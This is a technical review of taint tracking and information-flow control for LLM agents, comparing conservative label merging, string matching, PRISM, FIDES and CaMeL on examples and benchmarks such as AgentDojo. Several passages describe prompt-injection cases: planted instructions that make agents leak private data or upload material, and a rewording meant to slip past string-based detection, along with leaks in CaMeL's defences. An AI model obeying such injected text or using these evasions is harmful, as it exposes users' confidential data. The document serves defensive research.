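# Semantic taint tracking in LLM agents: following evidence that has been paraphrased, summarised or combined

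## What taint tracking is and how a language model breaks it

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a program. A tracker labels each piece of data by its source, passes the label on to anything the program computes from that data, and checks the label before the program takes an action with consequences, such as sending a message or running a command. The technique is meant to catch untrusted input that steers a program and secrets that leave it.

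Taint tracking is usually applied to ordinary software, in which every computation follows written instructions. An LLM agent, by contrast, is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) read web pages, emails or files and choose which actions to take. The model can use a document without copying any of its words, and a label that follows copied text is then lost. Semantic taint tracking propagates labels according to how the model used the content, whether or not the output keeps the original wording.

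### Labels, sources and sinks

The mathematics dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every file or variable in a system to a security class and defined which classes may pass information to which others. A value computed from several inputs takes the *join* of their classes, which is the least restrictive class that is still at least as restrictive as each of them:

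label(f(a₁, …, aₙ)) = label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ)

With only two classes, public and confidential, a single confidential input makes the result confidential. The rule does not depend on what the function f does, so multiplying a secret salary by zero gives a result that is still labelled confidential.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) applied taint tracking to Android phones. It attaches a *taint label* to private data where the data enters the system, at a *source* such as the location service. Each instruction has its own rule for propagating labels. Copying a variable copies its label, combining two variables produces the union of their labels, and writing a constant into a variable clears its label. The labels also follow data into files and into messages between apps. A *sink* is a point where the data could do harm, which in TaintDroid is the network connection. When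 labelled data reaches it, TaintDroid records the label, the app and the destination.

TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data among 30 popular apps. Enck and colleagues judged 37 of these clearly legitimate and counted the other 68 as potential misuse, so a correctly traced flow was often not a violation. Fifteen of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by only 14%. To save memory, TaintDroid keeps one label for a whole array, so a harmless value stored beside a private one can be labelled private.

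Systems sometimes have to release labelled data. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a statistician who needs the average from a secret salary database. By the join rule, the average is as secret as the salaries. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised removal of a secrecy label. Its counterpart for trust labels is endorsement, which upgrades untrusted data to trusted. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that settles only one of these can fail. For example, if a shop may log any four digits of a credit card number and nobody controls which four, an attacker can collect the whole number over several purchases.

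### Explicit and implicit flows

In the statement `if a = 0 then b := c`, data moves from c to b when the assignment runs. Denning calls this an *explicit flow*. There is also an *implicit flow* from a to b, even when the assignment does not run, because the value of b afterwards can reveal whether a was zero.

A tracker can try to catch implicit flows by adding the label of the tested condition to everything the program writes inside the branch. A three-line program that Denning takes from the computer scientist J. S. Fenton defeats this. Let a be a secret bit, and let b and c start out public:

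```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the first test fails, so c stays false and public. The second test then succeeds and b becomes true, but b stays public because that test involved only c, which is still public. If a is false, the first test succeeds, so c becomes true and takes on the secret label of a. The second test then fails, and b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up with the same value as a but a public label, so the secret leaks through an assignment that did not run.

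Denning's repair relies on a compiler that reads the whole program before it runs. The compiler finds that the first branch could change c, and inserts an instruction that raises the label of c whichever way the test goes. To do this, it needs the code of the branch not taken. TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows because phone apps arrive without their source code, and the paper acknowledges that a malicious app could leak data through its control flow.

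### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that most agents run. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's task, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a tool, the program, which alone can run tools, runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A *call* is one invocation of the model, including its full prompt and output.

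A source is any input whose influence is to be tracked, such as a web page, an email or a confidential note. A sink is an action with consequences. Labels record how far each source deserves trust, who may see it, or both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) illustrates both uses of tracking. It describes experimental support for such labels in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and in the Microsoft Agent Framework.

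The first concerns untrusted text that causes an agent to act. For example, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for material from a private one, and an agent with access to both posts the private material in reply. If the issue is labelled "untrusted" and the private files are labelled "private", a policy can forbid the agent from posting publicly once it has read both.

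The second concerns secrets leaking through an output, which can happen without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't cleared to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people who could read both. That is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send Marco an answer on its own. The same rule would block a reply to Marco that only set a date for lunch, because the label covers everything the model read, and the model may have used only part of it.

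Ordinary taint tracking is more exact because a program's code states its dependencies. The line `total := price + tax` shows that `total` depends on `price` and `tax`. When analysts can't read a component's code, they use a *data-flow summary*, a short statement of which inputs affect which outputs. Enck and colleagues reviewed 185 internal methods of Android's virtual machine in this way and had to adapt the tracking for only five. A summary of a method that copies an array stays accurate because the method does the same thing on every run.

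A model call offers no such regularity. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write it as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the texts that the program inserts into it, M is the model and o is the output. A log can contain everything here except the workings of M, and those decide which of the inserted texts shaped o. The answer also changes from one call to the next. The same text may come through word for word, in paraphrase, as a single number or not at all; in one of their examples an entire product review becomes the output "4".

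Implicit flows are even harder to track. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) points out that a model's branching happens inside its neural network weights. Even when the weights are openly published, they contain no line like "if the rating is low, write to someone else", and no untaken branch that a compiler could use to work out what might have happened, so Denning's repair cannot be applied.

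The cautious fallback, called conservative merge, is to give every output the labels of everything in the prompt. This causes *label creep*, the spread of labels to data not derived from the labelled source. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source code repositories and found that 12–14% of the inserted texts had not reached the output.

Even the fallback does not fully protect secrets. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for their labelled agent loop covers only data that passes directly into a tool call. Someone who can see the order in which the agent uses its tools may still infer a little about the secrets that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would in effect require the agent to take no publicly visible action after reading anything confidential, which few users would accept.

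### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is looking for a supplier. On the first day, it reads three web reviews of supplier K, which give 2, 3 and 4 stars out of 5, and a confidential budget note that sets a limit of 48,000 euros. It saves a short summary of the reviews, which gives the average rating as 3.0 and says in the agent's own words that customers report delivery problems. On the second day, its prompt contains the summary, the budget note and a standing company rule to drop any supplier with an average rating below 3.5. The agent emails a different supplier, L, with an offer of 47,500 euros.

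The reviews are public and untrusted, since anyone can post one. The note is trusted and confidential. Between these four sources and the email lie five transformations:

| Day | What goes in | What comes out | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers' complaints about deliveries | A remark in the agent's own words | Paraphrase |
| 1 | Three full reviews | One short summary | Compression |
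| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 stars | A mean of 3.0 | Aggregation |
| 2 | A ceiling of 48,000 euros | An offer of 47,500 euros | Inference |
| 2 | A mean of 3.0 and the 3.5 rule | An email to L, none to K | Decision |

*Sightline*, by Xu and colleagues, defines influence broadly enough to cover every row. A source *reaches* an output if the output copies or transforms the source's content, or if that content determined a decision, a selection or a computed value in the output. Being in the prompt is not enough. On the first day, for example, the budget note was in the prompt when the model wrote about supplier K, but the summary did not use it.

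This definition applies to a single call, but the reviews are two calls away from the email. They reach the summary, and the summary reaches the email, but those two links alone don't show that the reviews reach the email. The email depends on the mean rating and not on the remark about deliveries, so a fourth web page that had contributed only to that remark would have reached the summary without reaching the email.

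A source can reach an output in two ways, which correspond roughly to explicit and implicit flows in a program. In *content flow*, the source's content can be recovered from the output, possibly reworded, as with the customers' complaints in the summary. In *control influence*, the source affects whether the agent acts, or which action it takes, but leaves none of its content in the output. The reviews of K influence the email to L in this way, since the email mentions neither K nor any rating.

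Some cases combine control influence and content flow. To illustrate control influence, Cai and colleagues describe an agent that reads a search result containing planted instructions and then uploads its material to an outside address instead of running code as it normally would. They count this as influence without a trace in the data, but the upload address comes directly from the planted text, so the call shows both forms. The budget note is another mixed case. Supplier L can infer from an offer of 47,500 euros that the company can pay at least that much, and a supplier who guesses that buyers bid just under their limit can come close to the exact ceiling. Part of the note's content is therefore recoverable, which makes this content flow, although no string in the email matches the note.

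Information can also reach an output without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. All three reviews would still have reached the email if a competitor of supplier K had made them up.

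A tracker can make two kinds of error. If it reports the budget note as unused because the figure 48,000 never appears in the email, it has made a *miss*, and the company unknowingly reveals its negotiating position. Marking the first day's summary as confidential because the note was in the same prompt is a *spurious flow*, which stops the company from sharing a digest of public reviews. The join rule labels the email both "untrusted" and "confidential", so a strict policy would block it for both reasons, although the agent did what the company wanted.

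To do better than that, a tracker has to use what the agent leaves behind to work out which of the four sources the email depends on. The email contains a supplier's name and a price. The prompt that produced it contained a summary, a rule and a budget note, but none of the three reviews.

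## How models transform evidence and what string matching misses

The simplest way to find out which sources an output depends on is to search the output for their text. The search takes very little compute and needs no access to the model, but how well it works depends on how much of a source's wording the model keeps.

### Five levels of preservation

In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu and colleagues classified what models do with the texts that programs insert into their prompts. Their classification, PRISM, draws on quantitative information flow, a theory that treats a computation as a channel and measures how much of the input comes through. A channel that always gives the same answer carries nothing, and one that copies its input carries everything. PRISM divides the range between these extremes into five levels:

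| Level | Inserted text | Output |
|---|---|---|
| L4, lexical preservation | "GDP of France" | A sentence that contains the same phrase |
| L3, semantic preservation | "fix the login bug" | "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| L2, compressed | A 500-word document | A two-sentence summary |
| L1, signal extraction | A product review | "4", a score for the reviewer's opinion |
| L0, blocked or absent | "You are a helpful assistant" | No trace of the text |

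PRISM also records the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON or a table, or something executable such as code or a shell command. The form affects what the program does next. The agent runs an attacker's shell command if the model outputs it as the argument of a tool that runs commands, but not if the model only mentions it in a sentence.

Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from the levels and forms. They checked these against 200 randomly chosen examples and added ten more labels, and a second round of checking added none. The 25 labels fall into eight groups. Verbatim copying (L4) includes echoing a keyword, rewriting (L3) includes translation and changes of tone, and compression (L2) includes ordinary summaries. One group covers L1, where the model reduces a text to a decision, a score or a category. L0 has two groups, one for texts that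 the model cannot or will not use and one for texts with little or no visible effect. The last two groups span the levels. One covers texts that constrain the format of the output, and the other covers texts that prompt the model to generate something new, such as a program.

The data came from PromptSet, a public collection of Python applications that call language models. Xu and colleagues built an agent that found each call, inferred a plausible value for each inserted text from the surrounding code, filled in the prompt and ran it. After cleaning, 8,119 pairs of inserted text and output remained. The inserted texts are realistic guesses rather than values recorded from people using the applications.

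Some content survived in 93% of the pairs, at one or more of the levels from L1 to L4. The remaining 7% were fully blocked, a smaller share than in the newer collection used for *Sightline*. More than one label applies to 76.3% of the pairs. For example, a model may repeat a product's name from a review and summarise the rest.

Language models from three families applied the labels consistently, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With human experts included, kappa was 0.72. Xu and colleagues also estimated a 0.09% probability that the next file would need a new label.

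Agreement among raters does not prove that their labels are correct, because they all work from the visible prompt and output. For example, the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" may change the tone of every answer without leaving any specific evidence that a rater could identify.

### From labels to flows

PRISM turns the labels into a yes-or-no answer with a short rule. Let L(p) be the set of labels given to an inserted text p, and let N contain the four labels that mean the model did not use it: Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal. Then

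p reaches the output if and only if L(p) ⊄ N

PRISM counts an inserted text as reaching the output if at least one of its labels is outside N. This rule is cautious in doubtful cases, so if the output rests mostly on common knowledge, PRISM places the text at L0 but still counts it. The rule can miss a flow only if the model used a text and every label on it is wrongly N.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule inside a taint analysis that checks whether inserted text can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) with recall (the share of real flows that are reported). Propagating every label scored 47.5%. This method misses no real flows, so its score implies that only about 31% of the flows it reported were real. Asking a language model directly scored 62.8%, and PRISM scored 81.7%. Most of PRISM's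 remaining errors came from tracing the output through ordinary code after the model call, so 81.7% probably understates how well it handles the call itself.

A smaller test used six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. PRISM flagged the flow in all six vulnerable versions and in none of the patched ones. In five of the patched versions the model ignored the attacker's text, and in the sixth it refused to act on it.

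Only a minority of programs benefit. The researchers used PRISM to remove irrelevant lines from an analysis of 295 Python files, but 263 of the files contained no unused text. The average reduction was 1.1% over all files and 23.1% over the 14 files in which PRISM removed anything.

PRISM is also expensive to run on every call. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues found that one labelling model took about 13 seconds and 4 cents to judge one inserted text. Checking a single call with three labellers and 20 texts in the prompt would cost about $2.50. String comparison is practically free, so it is worth finding out how much it can detect.

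### Three ways to compare strings

A tracker can add a marker, a random and unique string, to a source before the model reads it, and later search the arguments of each sink for that string. Cai and colleagues use this as the first check in NeuroTaint, a tool that audits an agent's log after a run. A match is near-certain proof of a flow, because the model could hardly produce the string by chance. However, the tracker must be able to alter the source, which Cai and colleagues warn may be impossible with a live web page.

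Without a marker, the tracker can look for the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of characters that two texts share. It fills in a grid with one text along each side. Let S(i, j) be the length of the shared run that ends at character i of text a and character j of text b:

S(i, j) = S(i−1, j−1) + 1 if aᵢ = bⱼ, otherwise 0

The largest number in the grid is the length of the longest match. A single changed character resets the count to zero, so light editing breaks a long match into short ones.

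The longest common subsequence is more forgiving. The shared characters or words must come in the same order in both texts, but other material may stand between them. Here C(i, j) is the best result for the first i units of a and the first j units of b:

C(i, j) = C(i−1, j−1) + 1 if aᵢ = bⱼ, otherwise max(C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1))

A mismatch now leaves the count where it was. NeuroTaint divides the final count by the length of the shorter text:

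score = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|)

Dividing by the longer text would push almost every score towards zero, since a web page may have thousands of words and a tool argument only ten. NeuroTaint reports a flow when the score is at least 0.15, but requires at least 0.40 when it uses strings as evidence of control influence.

### The methods on the purchasing agent

Suppose that four of the texts in the purchasing example read as follows:

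- First review: "Supplier K sent my order three weeks late. 2 stars."
- Summary: "Supplier K averages 3.0 stars; customers report delivery problems."
- Budget note: "Our limit for this order is 48,000 euros."
- Email to L: "We can offer 47,500 euros for this order."

The longest substring that the review and the summary share is "Supplier K". A subsequence can skip words, so it also includes "stars". That makes three of the summary's nine words, a score of 0.33. The note and the email share "for this order", three words out of eight, for a score of 0.38.

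Both scores pass the 0.15 threshold and both flows are real, but the matching words have little to do with the information the model used. The complaint about lateness and the ceiling of 48,000 euros contributed nothing to either score.

The email shares no words with the summary or with the company's rule about ratings below 3.5. Together, the summary and the rule explain why the agent wrote to L instead of K, but a string comparison misses both. Markers would not help, because nothing would lead the model to copy a random code from a budget note into a price offer.

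Sorted by PRISM's levels, the results look like this:

| Level | What the model used | What string matching finds |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The supplier's name, from review to summary | The exact name |
| L3 | "Three weeks late", which became "delivery problems" | Nothing |
| L2 | Three full reviews, which became one sentence | The name and the word "stars" |
| L1 | 2, 3 and 4 stars, which became 3.0 | The digit 3, in the second review only |
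| L1 | A limit of 48,000 euros, which became an offer of 47,500 | "00 euros", which many round prices share |
| L1 | A mean of 3.0 and the 3.5 rule, which ruled out K | Nothing |
| L0 | The budget note, unused in the first day's summary | Nothing, correctly |

In the last row, string matching improves on conservative merge, which would have marked the summary as confidential.

### Misses

Rewording is the most common cause of misses in ordinary answers. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared 71 sentences that a model had written from web pages, in answer to Chinese questions, with their inputs. They used a measure based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and BM25, a word-overlap score that search engines use. On a scale where 1 means a full match, the average scores were about 0.05 and 0.03. The scores were below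 published thresholds for detecting plagiarism or near-duplicates on 69 and 67 of the 71 sentences, respectively. In a separate test, replacing three quarters of the words at random reduced lexical similarity from 1.00 to 0.26, a drop roughly proportional to the share of words replaced.

Translation removes even more of the source text, since often only names and numbers survive it, and a change of script can remove the names too. Arithmetic replaces the numbers with results calculated from them. A one-word decision leaves almost nothing to compare. An agent that reads a ten-page contract and answers "no" has used the contract, but no string search could show it.

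Exact matching does better when someone tries to extract the text itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, attacked agents with prompts designed to make them reveal private data. In 200 samples labelled for leaks, exact matching caught 88 leaks and missed 12 others that disclosed useful content in another form. The miss rate is probably higher than 12% in everyday use, where nobody is asking the agent to repeat its sources.

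A marker can also disappear when the text around it survives word for word. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested Vigil and Rebuff, two tools that put a marker in front of an application's hidden instructions and raise an alarm if the marker appears in an answer. With default settings, both tools missed every leak in the tests because the model repeated the instructions without the marker. These results cast doubt on Cai and colleagues' expectation that an appended marker will survive most summaries. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a source went unused.

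### False matches

Common phrases cause the opposite error. Suppose the second day's prompt had also contained a message from the warehouse: "Please keep the loading bay free for this order." The message would share "for this order" with the email to L and score 3/8, or 0.38, the same as the budget note, even though the agent used the note and ignored the message. Names cause the same error. An irrelevant page about supplier K's new office would match the summary as well as a review does.

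Short arguments match by accident even more easily. A quantity of 3, a country code or the word "yes" probably appears somewhere in any long prompt. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a defence that requires a chain of facts from which the agent could have derived each argument. It traces each fact back to a passage in the task or in a tool's output. A matching string in the prompt is not enough to justify an argument.

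Matching favours long sources because they contain more sentences that could match. In Hou and colleagues' tests, a web page typically had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user's question had two or three. When they compared each output sentence with every input sentence and chose the best match, they picked the web page too often and identified the right type of source about 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 73% when they first chose the best passage from each document and then compared only those passages. Their scores measured similarity of meaning, but string matching has the same statistical problem.

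Even a long, exact match can mislead if the same fact is available elsewhere. Supplier L's address might appear on a web page, in the user's instructions and in the company's contact list. A string search finds all three but does not show which one the model relied on. If the fact is well known, the model may also have learned it in training and may have used none of them.

### Why no threshold fixes both errors

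Lowering the threshold keeps every flow the tracker already reported and adds more, some real and some spurious. Raising it removes flows of both kinds. At a threshold of zero, every source counts as used, as in conservative merge.

A threshold works well only if real flows mostly score higher than unused sources, and in the purchasing example they do not. The budget note and the warehouse message both score 0.38, so a threshold of 0.15 reports both and a threshold of 0.40 reports neither. The company's rule scores zero although it influenced the email, so any threshold low enough to include it would include every source.

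Cai and colleagues chose a low threshold of 0.15 because tool arguments are short and even a small overlap can be informative. When they varied NeuroTaint's thresholds one at a time, lower values gave more false alarms and higher values gave more misses. Overall F1 changed little across the values they tried, varying most at the lower end of the two string thresholds.

*Sightline* gives the clearest measure of how much accuracy is lost by relying on string matching. Xu and colleagues compared the longest common substring with attention reading, which measures how strongly a model attends to each source while processing the output. They used the open model Qwen3-8B to read recorded calls made by three other models. Attention reading scored between 83 and 85 on Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for used and unused sources. Substring matching scored 14.3 to 15.5 points lower, which puts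 it at roughly 68 to 71. This is still well above the score of about 47 for reporting every source as used, a method that never identifies an unused source.

### What strings still do well

A model usually has to copy bank account numbers, email addresses, web addresses and passwords exactly for them to work. A bank account number with one wrong digit, for example, belongs to another account or to none.

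Cai and colleagues give an example of a rewrite meant to defeat string comparison. An instruction to forward all emails to a certain address becomes a remark that it is best practice to copy in an archiving service at that address. The two sentences share only the address, one word out of seven, so their word-overlap score is 0.14, just below the threshold of 0.15. A tracker that searched for the address on its own would find it. It therefore makes sense to extract values such as addresses first and match them separately, so that the surrounding words cannot dilute the score.

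*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks between cooperating agents, checks for leaks in three steps. It first searches for planted markers, which produce no false positives. It then looks for known formats, such as US social security numbers, medical diagnosis codes and card numbers that pass the standard checksum. Finally, a language model looks for reworded disclosures. The format check can detect a card number but not where it came from, so a tracker still has to compare the number with the values in its sources.

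Markers work best in content that the agent needs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) planted them in web pages and server responses to trace agents back to their owners. A plain string search recovered every marker placed in a conversation or a server's response. Before an agent reads a web page, other software often strips or condenses it, and markers in file names and visible text survived this better than those in metadata or hidden fields. The eight most durable of 30 marker types each survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model condensed the page. Filtering out markers also lowered the agents' success rate on a set of hacking exercises, from 46% to 27% with a general filter and to 9% with one designed to find these markers, although both filters had instructions to keep useful content.

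A distinctive value can also provide test cases whose answer is certain. For *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues put a unique name, word, number or web address into 150 prompts for each of four models. The value appeared word for word in 476 of the 600 outputs, which proves a flow in each of those cases without anyone having to judge it. The other 124 outputs are inconclusive, since the model may have used the value without repeating it.

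*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) uses exact matching as a first step. For each argument of a tool call, the program looks for the same value first in the user's input or trusted constants, then in the results of earlier tools. If it finds no match, it checks whether the value is a recognisable transformation of a known source. If that check also fails, it gives a low-trust label to sensitive arguments whose origin is unclear and asks a language model about the rest.

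The order of these searches settles ties in favour of the user. If the user and an untrusted web page both mention supplier L's address, the address is attributed to the user, whichever text the model relied on. That may be acceptable for an address the user supplied, but it is riskier for a quantity of 3, which the user could have mentioned in a different context.

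## Labelling everything the model writes

Conservative merge applies Denning's join rule to every model call, regardless of the prompt's content. The template around the inserted texts also counts as an input. It normally comes from the developer, and Costa and colleagues give such text the lowest label, trusted and public, which doesn't change the result of a join. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the join as the default for anything a model generates. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, allows no exceptions, so a label stays even if the model appears to have ignored the labelled text.

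### Why it misses nothing in the prompt

A model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and the random choices made in sampling. The developer fixed the weights before the agent read any sources, and the random choices do not depend on the sources, so a source can affect the output only through the prompt. If the prompt contains the source's text, the join includes its label. If the prompt contains only a summary of the source, the same argument applied to the call that produced the summary shows that the summary already carries the label. The argument makes no assumption about what the model did with the text, so it holds for paraphrase, arithmetic and one-word decisions.

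The argument assumes that every input has a correct label, but the software around the model can lose labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL, a label-tracking agent system discussed below, treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string. The argument also does not cover information that bypasses the prompt, for example when a program sends one of two fixed messages depending on a model's answer.

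### Four labels on every message

In the purchasing example, let R1, R2 and R3 be the labels of the three reviews and N the label of the budget note. Suppose that on the third day, in the same conversation, a colleague asks when the warehouse opens.

| Output | What the prompt contained | Labels after merging | Sources that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, day 1 | Three reviews, budget note | R1, R2, R3, N | R1, R2, R3 |
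| Email to L, day 2 | Summary, company rule, budget note | R1, R2, R3, N | R1, R2, R3, N |
| Opening hours, day 3 | The conversation so far, the colleague's question | R1, R2, R3, N | None of the four |

The email's labels are all correct, and the summary has one too many. All four labels on the answer about opening hours are wrong. Every later message will also have those four labels, because each prompt includes the earlier messages.

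*APPA* (2026), which proposes agents that can recover from such restrictions, proves that this process ends in a fixed state. Each label consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust, and a new input can only remove readers or lower the trust. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can change at most eleven times. Later inputs can't restore the lost readers or trust, however harmless they are.

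### What the extra labels cost

In a single call, the excess labelling is modest, since Xu and colleagues found that 12–14% of inserted texts were unused. The open-source programs they examined inserted an average of about 1.7 texts per call. In the agent runs they examined, a tool call had about 4.3 labelled inputs, so there were more labels to spread.

Excess labelling compounds when outputs become inputs. Suppose a text passes through a chain of calls, and each call uses what it received with probability 0.87, independently of the others. The chance that every call used its input is 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50 after five calls and 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25 after ten, but conservative merge reports a flow every time. Real chains will differ, since some kinds of text are ignored more often than others, and a source that stays in the conversation can influence a late call directly.

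Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread among cooperating agents, without using a language model. Each task was a set of interdependent tool calls, some of which introduced a "sensitive" label. An agent kept every label it received. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

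When four out of 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points, because the coordinator picks up every label it passes on. The comparison was with an ideal layout in which agents contact each other directly and only when a task requires it. Using more agents reduced the share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Direct links are hard to monitor, though, because connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Since labels spread even in the ideal layout, Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a way to remove labels as well as a good design.

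### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

If the planner, the model that chooses the actions, never reads a labelled text, its prompt does not acquire the label. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models to keep untrusted text away from the planner. The planner has the tools, and an isolated model without tools reads the untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version in which the isolated model's answers are stored in memory and the planner refers to them by name. The planner can then have a stored answer sent to John, for example, without reading it. Hostile instructions in the untrusted text may still change what John receives, but they cannot make the planner call another tool.

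FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, hides only what it has to. It works in four steps:

1. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the current label of the conversation.
2. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass that name to a tool, or ask the isolated model a question about the content. The answer goes into a new variable.
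4. Before a tool runs, the program replaces the names with the contents, which still have their own labels, and checks the policy.

A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message body. In the purchasing example, the reviews and the budget note would go into separate variables. The isolated model would write the summary from the three reviews alone, so the summary would carry the labels R1, R2 and R3 but not the spurious N. This requires no analysis of the model's internals. If the planner needs to read a variable, it can open it, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

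Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks hidden in the data that agents read. They treated a data field as untrusted if any of the attacks used it. With the model GPT-4o and no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
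| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Conservative merge, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, conservative merge cut the completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Travel was the exception. Its policies let many tools run on untrusted data, so conservative merge did not lower the completion rate there, and GPT-4o had trouble handling the variables FIDES uses. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over conservative merge grew to 16 points.

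Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the simpler method, conservative merge. The advantage of FIDES over conservative merge is that it completes more tasks.

Most of the tasks that FIDES cannot do are ones in which the data determine the next action. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the resulting payment. Tasks that depend on data in this way make up 44% of the banking set and 43% of the Slack set, but only 5% of the workspace set. One such task succeeded by luck. The user had asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious, and the agent did so because of a large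 amount, without opening the hidden description.

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons favour the ordinary agent, because in practice it asks a person to approve most consequential actions, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when a policy check fails. They counted approvals and found that even basic label tracking needed up to 1.5 times fewer on AgentDojo, with no loss of completed tasks. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. It can ask the user to vouch once for an email containing ten requests, instead of asking for ten approvals. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

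### CaMeL: fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planner write a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. A custom Python interpreter then runs the program. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes, it tracks where each value came from and what it depends on, and checks policies at tool calls. For the purchasing agent, the program might contain these lines:

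```
stars = [ask_isolated("How many stars?", r) for r in reviews]
offer = ask_isolated("Name a price just under our limit", note)
if mean(stars) < 3.5:
    send_email("supplier L", offer)
```

Here most of the dependencies are explicit in the code, as in ordinary software. The ratings carry R1, R2 and R3, and the offer carries only N. Conservative merge still applies within each call to the isolated model, but each call's prompt contains a single source.

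The reviews influence the email only through the `if`, which makes this an implicit flow. *SPA* (2026), a related design, covers such flows with an extra term in the join:

label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The x's are the step's inputs, and pc is the combined label of the conditions that led to the step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that without pc, an attacker could learn one bit of information from whether the program sends the constant 1 or 0.

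CaMeL includes the condition's label when a branch calls a tool directly, but Garby and colleagues found that it still fails on Fenton's program from the 1970s because it raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs. They found a second leak in the ordinary Python loop that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker can use the loop to repeat the test and extract the secret one bit at a time.

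A compiler can check the planner's program before it runs, as Denning's repair requires, because the program has source code. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write code in Scala and wrap secrets in a special type. The compiler lets a program process a wrapped secret only with functions that have no access to files or the network, and the result stays wrapped.

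Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With policy checks off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With checks on, it completed 18 of 48 with each model. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with checks off, and in none of the 588 that finished with checks on.

Those figures suggest that most of the attacks fail because of the fixed program more than the labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports the same pattern in another test, in which CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the program for the user's task never uses. AgentDojo therefore tests the labels themselves much less than its number of attacks implies.

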